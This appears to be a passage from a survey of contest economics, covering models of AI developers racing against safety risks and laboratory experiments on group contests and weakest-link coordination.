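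When teams know only their own capability, the more capable ones take more precautions and still win, so the winner is also the most careful team. In the two-team example, the winner's system has an average disaster risk of 33%, while the loser's would have had a 67% risk. If the less careful team's system set the risk for everyone and the teams behaved the same way, the risk would double. The model therefore understates the danger when all developers release their systems.

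Extra teams usually increase the risk, contrary to Polborn's result. In the case without information, adding teams leaves the gain from cutting safety unchanged but lowers the expected harm to the team that cuts it. A team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins, which with five teams happens only a fifth of the time. Polborn's developers, by contrast, bear the whole risk they create whether they win or lose. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is 4 and e is ½, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

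### Two firms that can respond to each other

Polborn's developers choose once, at the same time, whereas real firms can watch their rivals and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed below 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Only the leader's position affects the danger, so the leader is the weakest link.

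The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by keeping level with the safety threshold. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, determines which they choose. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold, which rises at half the top speed. Suppose also that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it alone moves at top speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when only its rival does.

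If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both slow to half speed, that rate falls by 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger, so lasting restraint cannot be an equilibrium. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing to half speed cuts the growth from the firm's own progress from 2 to 1, while the rival's progress reduces its profits as much as before. The firm therefore keeps racing unless the hazard is above 1.

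Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms face the usual weakest-link problem, in which each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one example from the paper, where the hazard grows with distance, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately.

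A moderately dangerous technology can therefore be deadlier than a very dangerous one. With a hazard of 0.4, the firms race and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. With a hazard of 1.2, they can start at the safety threshold and stay there without any risk. This safety depends on the firms knowing the hazard, and could fail badly if they underestimated it.

Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm can use the delay to build a lead that its rival discovers too late. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, pacing is possible only when the delay is short enough. At the discount rate of 3 used in the paper's examples, the longest delay that allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

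In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had earlier studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition advances the technology only up to a definite limit. If firms learn this only after a delay, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium. If each firm also fears that its rival may be irrational and never stop, racing until disaster can become the only equilibrium.

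Neither paper models more than two firms. In the model of pacing, safety research also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they cannot increase safety by spending more on research.

### Labs that race faster when they have to be safer

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what happens if a rule makes every lab spend more on safety but lets it choose its speed. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to research that makes its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

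Faster research leaves less time to learn about safety before the most dangerous stage, but it also brings a lab's arrival date forward, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the potential gains of every lab.

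A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

n · r + k · (n − 1) · s

where r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how much a head start improves the odds, and s is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, k = 0.075 and s = ½, the figure is 8.3%. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 from the contest. A rule that set one speed for all the labs, to maximise their joint payoff, would require only 0.25%.

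| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs decide alone, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest, so that speed no longer affects who wins the prize, closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, even though each lab still ignores most of the harm it might do to the others. But the contest and the ignored harm reinforce each other, so the share of the gap attributed to the contest depends on which one Gan removes first. If each lab already counts the full hazard it adds, removing the contest closes the remaining 39%.

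Gan then raises the safety share at every lab from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by increasing capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, which is all they have left. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, so the rule helps, but less than it would if the labs kept their earlier speed. Under a common speed limit with the same safety share, the risk would be 4%.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it yielded 25% more knowledge and labs kept their research share at 50%, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs respond by raising the share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement is lost.

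This response relies on strong assumptions. In the model, labs earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose nothing by taking computing power away from them. A lab with profitable customers would have a reason to speed up less. Each lab also fixes the share of its computing power that goes to research for the whole period, so it cannot react if a rival pulls ahead.

### Separate dangers and shared ones

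In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab harms all of them, but the strict weakest-link rule does not apply because each lab adds its own hazard to a total. A careful lab therefore makes everyone somewhat safer even if the others are careless. In Polborn's model, the developers face the same unknown threshold, and only the least careful developer's level of care affects the risk.

Suppose each of three developers has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the overall risk is 27%, and making one developer perfectly safe lowers it to 19%. If all three would fail for the same reason and in the same circumstances, the overall risk is 10%, and making one of them perfectly safe doesn't lower it.

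Real developers probably fall between these cases. They use similar methods, so one flaw could affect them all, but each can also make its own mistakes. The value of one developer's restraint depends on how much of the risk comes from shared flaws and how much from individual mistakes. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the speed of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. In Polborn's model, a developer that tightened its restrictions alone would achieve nothing, because its rivals would have no reason to follow.

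### More rivals, and where the numbers come from

Adding developers raises the risk in some models but not in others. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that a given hazard is spread over more labs, so each lab takes into account less of the hazard it adds. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms increase the risk, the reverse of Polborn's earlier result. In the newer model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

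These results differ because of their assumptions, not because one corrects an error in another. The assumptions concern how much of the danger a developer creates falls on the developer itself, and whether safety uses up resources. Whether a merger of two AI companies would reduce the risk depends on which assumptions hold, and that cannot be determined from the models.

The models are better at showing how a bad outcome can arise among people who don't want it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This reasoning could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster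 while investing heavily in the technology, though they might also do so if they simply thought their own company more careful than its rivals.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that race models apply to real development only as far as their assumptions hold, and that liability or the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. Polborn's model leaves out both. It also does not estimate decisiveness, which accounts for the difference between a 7% and a 42% risk for two developers with the same fears and the same prize.

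Gan also takes the 75% risk as an input, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the assumed racing speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for less of the gap. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs choose that speed, because impatience and disregard for one another's losses already make them go faster.

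## Laboratory contests between groups

Outside the laboratory, researchers can usually see how well a group performs but not how hard its members try, because performance also depends on ability and luck. In the laboratory, an experimenter can set each person's costs and valuation and record exactly what they spend. The contests between groups with valuations of 60/30/30 and 90/15/15 come from a laboratory experiment that Sheremeta ran with 108 undergraduates at Purdue University.

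Each session had 18 students and used one aggregation rule, with two sessions (36 students) per rule. Students played 30 rounds of the equal contest and 30 of the unequal one, with the order reversed in half of the sessions. Before every round, the computer shuffled the students into new groups of three and reassigned their roles, so each student was the strong member about a third of the time. Because the groups kept changing, they had no chance to build up a shared history.

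In each round, every student received 60 francs, an experimental currency, decided how many to spend on the contest, and kept the rest. Everyone knew all the valuations, and afterwards they saw both groups' efforts and which group had won. Ten of the 60 rounds counted for payment, and students earned $21 on average for about 70 minutes. The stakes were small, since winning the equal contest was worth $1.20 to a strong member and nobody could lose their own money.

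### Equal groups

The table shows average efforts in the equal contest, with predictions in brackets. The best-shot prediction assumes that the strong members act, and the weakest-link prediction is the best common equilibrium.

| Rule | Strong member | Each weak member | Group's total effort | Effective group effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 18.9 (15) | 10.8 (0) | 40.5 (15) | 40.5 (15) |
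| Best-shot | 15.2 (15) | 4.7 (0) | 24.6 (15) | 19.9 (15) |
| Weakest-link | 7.7 (7.5) | 7.0 (7.5) | 21.6 (22.5) | 4.8 (7.5) |

Under the additive rule, the students free-rode far less than theory predicts. About 70% of the weak members' choices were above zero, and the two weak members together supplied more than half of their group's effort. This left a weak member with an expected payoff of about 4 francs instead of 15, and because both groups overspent, neither improved its chance of winning.

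In the second half of the rounds, the strong members' efforts no longer differed measurably from the predicted 15. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the prediction assumes that the weak members spend nothing. Against a rival group spending 40.5, a strong member interested only in money would want their own group to spend about 9. The weak members were already contributing more than twice that, so such a strong member would have earned the most by spending nothing.

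Under the best-shot rule, weak members spent anything in only 28% of their choices. The strong member made the group's highest effort about three quarters of the time. Strong members spent an average of 15.2, almost exactly as predicted, but that average includes the 26% of choices in which they spent nothing. Otherwise, they spent about 20 on average. The predictions were therefore more accurate about who would act than about how much they would spend.

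Sheremeta suggests that the unequal valuations helped, because they made the strong member the obvious person to act. In an earlier best-shot experiment by Harrison and Hirshleifer, which had identical players and no rival group, people spent four times the predicted amount. Sheremeta (2015) reviewed the experimental literature in *Behavior in Group Contests* and found no other laboratory study of best-shot contests between groups, and none in which a best-shot group faced a weakest-link group.

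The weakest-link results look closest to theory, with average efforts of 7.7 and 7.0 against a predicted 7.5. Weak members spent nearly as much as strong ones, so free-riding almost disappeared. But nearly half of all individual choices were above the lowest in the group, so the group's effective effort was only 4.8, and about a third of what the students spent had no effect on the odds of winning.

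Sheremeta reads the averages as support for the best common equilibrium. Another reading fits at least as well, in which the students most often matched each other at an effort of around 5, which is also an equilibrium, and some members exceeded that level and pulled the average up towards 7.5. The gaps between members narrowed as the students gained experience. The poor matching did them little harm in this contest, because both groups had the same problem and the odds stayed even.

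### Unequal groups

The next table compares the results of the unequal contest with the predictions.

| Rule | Effective effort of the 90/15/15 group | Effective effort of the 60/30/30 group | Predicted wins for the 90/15/15 group | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 39.5 | 43.1 | 60% | 41% |
| Best-shot | 34.3 | 24.5 | 60% | 56% |
| Weakest-link | 4.0 | 4.9 | 33% | 42% |

The additive prediction failed. The 60/30/30 group was predicted to win 40% of the time but won 59%. Its strong member faced an opposing strong member who cared more about winning than in the equal contest, and was predicted to spend slightly less as a result, but spent about the same. Its weak members also spent more than the other group's, at 12.0 each compared with 7.2.

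Some of that 59% was probably luck. Average efforts of 43.1 and 39.5 give a 52% chance of winning, and with only 180 contests, the share of wins could easily differ from the true odds by several points. Even 52% is well above the predicted 40%, so the favourite did lose its advantage. But the 60/30/30 group spent only 9% more than its rival, which is modest support for Sheremeta's advice that firms should usually split bonuses more evenly.

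Under the other two rules, the group that theory favours did win more often. Spending still exceeded predictions. In the best-shot contest, the strong member, with a valuation of 90, spent 32.9 on average instead of the predicted 21.6. In the weakest-link contest, the strong member of the 90/15/15 group averaged 7.5 and the weak members 5.6, compared with a prediction of 3.3. Sheremeta suggests that the strong member was trying to get the others to spend more. If so, the attempt had little success, because the group's effective effort was only 4.0.

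### Why people overspend

Two common explanations, attitude to risk and dislike of unequal payoffs, do not fit Sheremeta's additive results. Before the contests, the students chose between safe and risky payments, and 76% of them were risk-averse, which Sheremeta argues should have made them spend less. In the equal contest, the predicted efforts already give every member the same expected payoff, so students who wanted equality had no reason to depart from those efforts.

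Sheremeta considers three other possibilities: people enjoy winning, they spend freely because the experimenter gave them the money, or they identify with their group.

The enjoyment of winning cannot by itself explain the weak members' behavior. If winning gave every member pleasure worth an extra 20 francs, the valuations in the equal contest would rise to 80, 50 and 50, but under the additive rule the strong member would still do all the work. The group's predicted effort would rise only from 15 to 20.

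The free endowment alone doesn't explain the difference between the rules either. Students had the same 60 francs under every rule, yet weak members spent 10.8 under the additive rule and 4.7 under the best-shot rule. Simple mistakes would raise average spending, because a weak member whose best choice is zero can only err upwards, but that is true under both rules.

Group identity, which Sheremeta considers the most likely explanation, fits this difference better. Every franc helps the group under the additive rule, but a weak member's franc is usually wasted under the best-shot rule. Any loyalty the students felt to their groups must have formed quickly, though, because the groups were anonymous and lasted for one round.

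Loyalty also cannot explain all of the spending. If all members cared only about their group's combined payoff, each group would spend 30 francs, and the students spent about a third more than that. At their actual level of spending, one more franc from a weak member raised that member's expected winnings by about 0.19 francs and the whole group's by about 0.74. Both gains are less than the franc spent, so even a completely selfless member should have spent less.

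Overspending also occurs in other contest experiments. Sheremeta's review reports median overspending of 72% across 30 experiments on contests between individuals. Overspending tends to be greater in contests between groups, with some groups spending up to five times the predicted amount. Competition between groups also increased physical effort in a field experiment by Erev and colleagues, in which people picking oranges produced 35% more when their group competed with another for a bonus. Output rose over time under competition and fell when the pickers were paid individually or shared their team's earnings.

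The review sorts the explanations into excessive competitiveness, excessive cooperation and a combination of the two, in which people are generous to their own side and hostile to the other. Most studies find the generosity, but fewer find the hostility. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025) point out in *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* that people in the same conflict may also have different aims. Averages can hide such differences. In Sheremeta's additive contest, about 30% of weak members' choices were zero, as theory predicts, while the rest averaged about 15.

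Being in a group may also make people more willing to start a contest. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) let people choose between fighting over resources and taking an alternative, and kept the expected monetary gain from fighting the same throughout. People chose to fight more often as members of a group than alone, especially when they outnumbered their opponent. Ke and colleagues think people get more non-monetary satisfaction from fighting in a group.

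### Letting members talk

Under the weakest-link rule, a group's lowest contribution limits its performance, so a group that cannot coordinate cannot overspend very effectively. Communication removes this limit. In *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) found that when members could talk within their own groups, they coordinated better, competed harder and ended up with lower payoffs.

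Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, extended the experiment to contests in which only one group could talk. Each group had three members, who all valued the prize at 60 and faced the same opponents for 30 rounds. Members of groups that were allowed to talk could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. In theory, any common effort from 0 to 15 is an equilibrium without communication, and if both groups can talk, their members should settle on 15.

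| Who can talk | Average individual effort | Effective group effort | Expected payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 11.2 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| Both groups | 20.1 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Only the member's own group | 14.0 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| Only the rival group | 11.3 | 8.9 | 12.0 |

When both groups could talk, members matched one another's efforts much more closely, but they spent more than the predicted 15 and their payoffs fell by about half. People overspent under this rule too once they could agree on a figure, so the restraint in the silent contests seems to have come partly from poor coordination.

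Members mostly used the messages to settle on a common effort. When both groups could talk, members reached an agreement in 82% of the chats. They urged one another to spend more in 33% of the chats and to spend less in 23%. Effort was higher when members urged one another to spend more, but the messages may not have caused this, since members who already wanted to spend more would be likely to say so. Some knew that spending more could lower their earnings, and one wrote that "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning".

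In another version, 24 groups played ten rounds in silence and then voted on whether to open a chat, which opened only if every member of the group agreed. Of the 72 students, 65 voted in favor, and 17 groups got a chat. In a second vote ten rounds later, 68 voted in favor and 20 groups got a chat. Groups that had chosen to talk competed about as hard as those that the experimenters had allowed to talk.

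Cason and colleagues compare this choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by talking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither talked. The payoffs they observed only partly fit this pattern. Against a silent rival, a group earned 22.7 per member by talking and 18.8 by staying silent. Against a rival that talked, it earned 9.9 by talking and 12.0 by staying silent. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the students had no clear financial reason to vote for a chat. Cason and colleagues suggest that people may like to communicate, or may care about winning and outdoing their rivals.

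In the 2012 experiment, communication between the groups had the opposite effect, making competition less destructive and raising payoffs. Other ways of strengthening cooperation within a group can be as costly as internal communication. Sheremeta's review describes an experiment by Abbink and colleagues in which members could punish free-riders in their own group, and effort rose to as much as nine times the predicted level.

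Heine and Riedl (2026), in *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest*, found that having leaders did not reduce overspending overall. They compared leaders who set an example with transactional leaders, who lead through rewards and penalties. Communication between the two sides' leaders reduced spending when they led by example, but not under transactional leadership.

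### Balanced and unbalanced matches

In theory, an organiser who wants a hard-fought contest should make the teams equally strong under the additive rule but not under the weakest-link rule. Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, form two pairs, and effort costs A the least and D the most. A balanced match puts A and D against B and C, while an unbalanced one puts A and B against C and D.

Under the additive rule, only the lower-cost member of each pair should work, so the balanced match is in effect A against B and the unbalanced match is A against C. The unbalanced match is less even and produces less effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the higher-cost member sets the pair's level of effort, so the balanced match is in effect C against D and the unbalanced match is B against D. Total effort is higher in the unbalanced match because B's costs are lower than C's.

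In *An experimental study of sorting in group contests*, Brookins, Lightle and Ryvkin (2015) tested the additive rule and confirmed that balanced matches produced more effort. All four types overspent, including C and D when they faced the much stronger pair. As in Sheremeta's additive contest, the weaker group did not give up.

Theory predicts that unbalanced matches produce more total effort than balanced ones in weakest-link contests, but this did not happen in the experiment reported in *Sorting and communication in weak-link group contests* (2018), also by Brookins, Lightle and Ryvkin. When group members could not talk, whether the match was balanced had no effect on total effort. When they could talk, balanced matches produced 33% more effort than unbalanced ones.

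An earlier version, *The effects of communication and sorting on output* (2015), traces this reversal to two pairs. Communication led B and C to spend more in balanced matches, and C and D to spend much less against A and B. This qualifies the results of Cason and colleagues, whose groups were evenly matched. Communication helps members act together, which may include agreeing to give up when they expect to lose.

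### Larger groups usually win

Laboratory experiments have given little support to the group-size paradox. According to Sheremeta's review, larger groups won more often in every experiment that had examined the question by 2015.

In the earliest of these contests, Rapoport and Bornstein set groups of three against groups of five, and each person chose whether to contribute. Members of the larger groups contributed less, as Olson would have expected, but their groups still won more often. Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy used groups of the same sizes and let people choose how much to spend. When the winners divided the prize equally, the group of three should in theory have had about a 63% chance of winning, but the group of five won more often.

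Two other studies, one by Abbink and colleagues and one by Ahn and colleagues, had groups of four compete against either one person or another group of four. In both studies, groups spent more than individuals did, contrary to the prediction of Katz and colleagues that size makes no difference.

Overspending offers a simple explanation. In Sheremeta's equal contest, each weak member spent about 11 francs instead of nothing, and if new members do the same, each one makes the group stronger. This explanation assumes that members' efforts are added together, as contributions or votes were in the review's experiments on group size. Those experiments therefore do not test whether a larger group is at a disadvantage under the weakest-link rule.

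## Laboratory tests of weakest-link coordination and of defending several targets

In a contest, it is hard to tell how much of a group's effort comes from trust among its members and how much from the pressure of a rival. Minimum-effort games have no rival group. Everyone's payoff rises with the lowest effort chosen in the group, and the members' only problem is to match one another's effort.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the best-known version in 1990 with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. In each round, everybody chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. They then learned the lowest effort in the group and chose again. Someone who chose x in a group whose lowest choice was m earned, in dollars,

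0.60 + 0.20m − 0.10x

The table gives the earnings for some of the possible choices.

| Own choice | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | – | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7, so the students had no conflict of interest and no reason to free-ride. But a student who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else chose 1, whereas choosing 1 guaranteed 70 cents.

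Suppose a student thinks the others will either all choose 7 or include somebody who chooses 1. Moving from 1 to 7 costs 60 cents and brings in $1.20 if all the others choose 7, so it pays only if the chance of that is above one half. In general, the chance has to exceed the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value to each member of a one-unit rise in the group's lowest effort. A student with one partner therefore needs to be more than 50% confident that the partner will choose 7, while a student with 15 others who choose independently needs to be about 95% confident in each of them.

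### Large groups collapse and fixed pairs hold

In the groups of 14 to 16 students, choices were widely scattered at first and then fell fast. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that 72% of the students had dropped to an effort of 1 within ten rounds. In all seven large groups, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third.

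Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects the results of this and similar experiments. The table shows the lowest choice in the fifth round. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for each group size, using the original payoffs.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 | Confidence needed in each other member |
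|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 91–92% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

The largest drop comes between two members and three, so even a small committee can be in trouble.

Group size is only part of the explanation, because the pairs did well only when partners stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90% of the students reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters formed new pairs every round, choices showed no clear trend. A student with a fixed partner can choose 7 for a round or two, at little cost, to show their aim. Some people seem to think of this at once. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) describes a two-person experiment by Clark and Sefton in which 60% of players with a fixed partner took the risky cooperative option in the first round, compared with 30% of those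 who would change partners.

The students in the large groups understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. Devetag and Ortmann note that effort collapsed again even after groups had coordinated on 7. That success did not give the students enough confidence to keep choosing 7 once a mistake could cost them money.

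Weber explains the collapse with a model adapted from Crawford's later work. In the model, people make similar first choices whatever the size of their group. Each then moves part of the way from their own last choice towards the group's last minimum, with some random variation. If each person has a 10% chance of starting low, 19% of pairs and 79% of groups of 15 will include a low starter. The others move down towards that person's choice, and nothing in the process brings the group back up.

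A companion experiment paid groups of nine according to their median effort. These groups settled at or near their first-round median, so one low choice did no lasting damage. However, Devetag and Ortmann point out that the penalty for mismatches also differed between the two experiments, so the change of rule may not fully explain the difference in results.

### Contributing in turn

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the additive, best-shot and weakest-link rules without a rival group. They wanted to know why people free-ride less than economists had predicted, and suspected it was partly because the amount of a public good is not always the sum of individual contributions.

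When people contributed in turn, Harrison and Hirshleifer's results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. This fits Varian's argument that someone who builds first has no reason to start low if the next person will match them. When everyone contributed at the same time, the results showed only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

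When group members contribute in turn, later contributors can see what they have to match, which removes much of the doubt that makes coordination fail in large groups. This helps the first person in a long line less, because they still have to trust everyone who comes after.

### Talk, penalties and cheaper effort

Groups often coordinate better when members can communicate before play. Devetag and Ortmann review an experiment by Blume and Ortmann that used the original payoffs but let members first announce the effort they intended to choose. Although the announcements were not binding, groups could move quickly to the highest effort. In a two-person game studied by Cooper and colleagues, two-way messages eliminated the many coordination failures that remained with one-way messages.

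Communication can have a large effect, though the clearest figures come from very little data. In *The Effect of Selected Intergroup Competition on Group Coordination*, Dąbrowski (2017) had one group of six play four silent rounds, and the lowest effort was always 1. The group then talked, and everyone chose 7 in the two remaining rounds. Two rounds are too few to show whether an agreement lasts. Weber notes that large groups often fail to coordinate even when they can communicate.

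Paying to take part has a similar effect to talking. In some experiments, people bid for a place in the game or paid a fixed fee, and the coordination failures disappeared. Someone who has paid to play would lose money at a low effort, and the other players know this, so they can expect that person to choose a higher effort.

Penalties also improve coordination. In *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012) let group members see each other's efforts and then pay to fine one another. Each fine took from the recipient twice what the sender paid. Most groups had coordinated badly before fines were introduced, and their results improved substantially afterwards.

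Groups do better when effort costs less or when a high minimum effort pays more, as the confidence calculation suggests. Standard equilibrium analysis does not predict these effects, because every common effort level remains an equilibrium as long as matching the others is worth its cost. Groups also do better when they play for longer or can raise their effort in small steps, because both reduce the cost of trying a higher level.

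Devetag and Ortmann conclude from this list that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, since real groups usually talk, watch each other and meet repeatedly. This is persuasive for pairs and small teams but less so for large groups, because several of the remedies work by making a group smaller or better acquainted.

### Growing a group slowly

Weber asked how firms with thousands of employees manage to coordinate when a dozen students in the laboratory cannot. One possible answer is that most firms start small and grow.

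In Weber's experiment, two students played alone for five or six rounds. Others then joined, nearly always one at a time, until 12 were playing. In nine sessions the newcomers knew the lowest number chosen in every earlier round. In the other three they had waited in another room and knew none of these results. Five other groups started with all 12 members. Each payoff was 40 cents lower than in the original game, so someone who chose 7 when another member chose 1 lost 30 cents.

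| How the group reached 12 members | Lowest choice in the fourth round with 12 members |
|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, newcomers did not know it | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine informed groups reached full size with a minimum of 7, which no group that started with 12 achieved. Only one of the three kept that minimum through the last round. In four of the nine sessions, the minimum fell in one of the final two rounds, which Weber says often happens near the end of these games.

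The evidence that growth helps is only suggestive because there were so few groups. Counting each session as one observation, Weber calculates that a difference this large between the informed groups and those that started at full size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Newcomers' knowledge of what the experienced pair had done seems to have mattered a great deal, because the pair's past choices could reassure only those who knew about them. In each of the uninformed sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round, and the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members.

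The speed of growth probably matters too. In a related experiment, Weber let four students decide how fast their groups grew, and all four added people too quickly. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with minimum efforts of 6 and 7. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) found in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* that slow growth also led to more cooperation than fast growth in a public-good game. Weber acknowledges that none of this helps a group that is already large and stuck at a low effort.

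### Competing against another group

A rival can help an existing group raise its minimum effort. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) had two groups play the minimum-effort game side by side and paid a bonus to each member of the group with the higher minimum. If the groups tied, they shared the bonus. Riechmann and Weimann (2008) studied a similar game in *Competition as a coordination device*. Riechmann (2005), in *Dynamic Behavior in Minimum Effort Coordination Games*, describes a version of it in which both groups received the full bonus after a tie.

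Riechmann compares the efforts in the second-to-last round:

| Setting | Average lowest effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| One group of seven, Bornstein and colleagues | 2.17 | 2.62 |
| One group of seven, Riechmann and Weimann | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| Two competing groups of seven, Riechmann and Weimann | 6.38 | 6.64 |
| Fixed pairs, Van Huyck and colleagues | 6.07 | 6.21 |

Groups of seven with a rival coordinated about as well as pairs, and still did so near the end of the game. The figure for competing groups comes from only four independent observations, but Riechmann reports that the competing groups studied by Bornstein and colleagues also coordinated efficiently.

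Group size cannot explain the improvement, because groups had seven members with or without a rival. It may explain part of the relatively good matching in the weakest-link contests of the previous section, where groups had only three members. Keeping the same people together is a less promising explanation for that matching. Sheremeta reshuffled groups every round and Cason and colleagues kept them together for 30 rounds, but in both experiments silent groups reached only half to two thirds of the effort in the best common equilibrium.

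The bonus gives members a financial reason to aim higher, but it is weaker than it looks because they still have to trust six strangers they cannot talk to. Suppose the bonus is 60 cents, the other payoffs are those of the original game, and the rival group is choosing 7. Choosing 7 instead of 1 now gains a member $1.20 if all six colleagues choose 7, twice as much as before, and still loses 60 cents if one of them chooses 1. To make 7 the better choice, a member must be at least 83% confident that each colleague will choose it, down from 89% without the bonus.

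Riechmann suggests that people also use the better group's minimum as a target. A group without a rival has only its own last result to go by, so one person's low choice pulls everybody down, but a group with a rival can recover by aiming for the rival's level. In Riechmann's model, each person has a 10% chance in every round of choosing at random. A group of n people at an effort of 7 then stays there for another round with probability 0.914ⁿ, which is 84% for a pair, 53% for a group of seven and 24% for a group of 16. If two groups of seven both follow whichever did better, they lose the effort level of 7 only when someone in each group chooses a lower effort in the same round, so the probability of keeping it rises to 78%.

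The model assumes that people follow the better group but does not explain why. Sheremeta's review offers group loyalty and the wish to win as possible reasons. People must at least be able to see the better group's results. Dąbrowski split a group of 19 students at random into two subgroups that did not see each other's results, and minimum effort stayed at 1 in both. When Dąbrowski instead put the students who had chosen the highest efforts together, their subgroups averaged minimums of 5.7 and 4.9, while the remaining students stayed at 1. Selecting members can therefore have some of the effect of competition, but only for those selected.

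Group members who match each other's effort better do not always earn more. In Riechmann and Weimann's game, both groups could win the bonus, so high effort was good for everyone. But Cason and colleagues found that in contests for a single prize, better matching within both groups can leave everyone with less.

### One defender with several targets

A lone defender of several targets doesn't have to wonder whether teammates will do their part. But the attacker may make mistakes, such as attacking only one target, which Kovenock and colleagues often saw in lottery contests.

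In a lottery contest, an attacker can earn less by striking only one target than by spreading the same effort over all of them. Suppose there are ten targets, with 1,000 at stake for the defender and 100 for the attacker. In equilibrium, the defender puts about 35 on each target and the attacker about 3.5, and all ten hold 39% of the time. If the attacker instead puts the same total on one target, all ten hold half the time, and the attacker's expected payoff falls from 26 to 15. Concentrating force would be the right strategy in an all-pay contest, and people may carry the habit over to a lottery.

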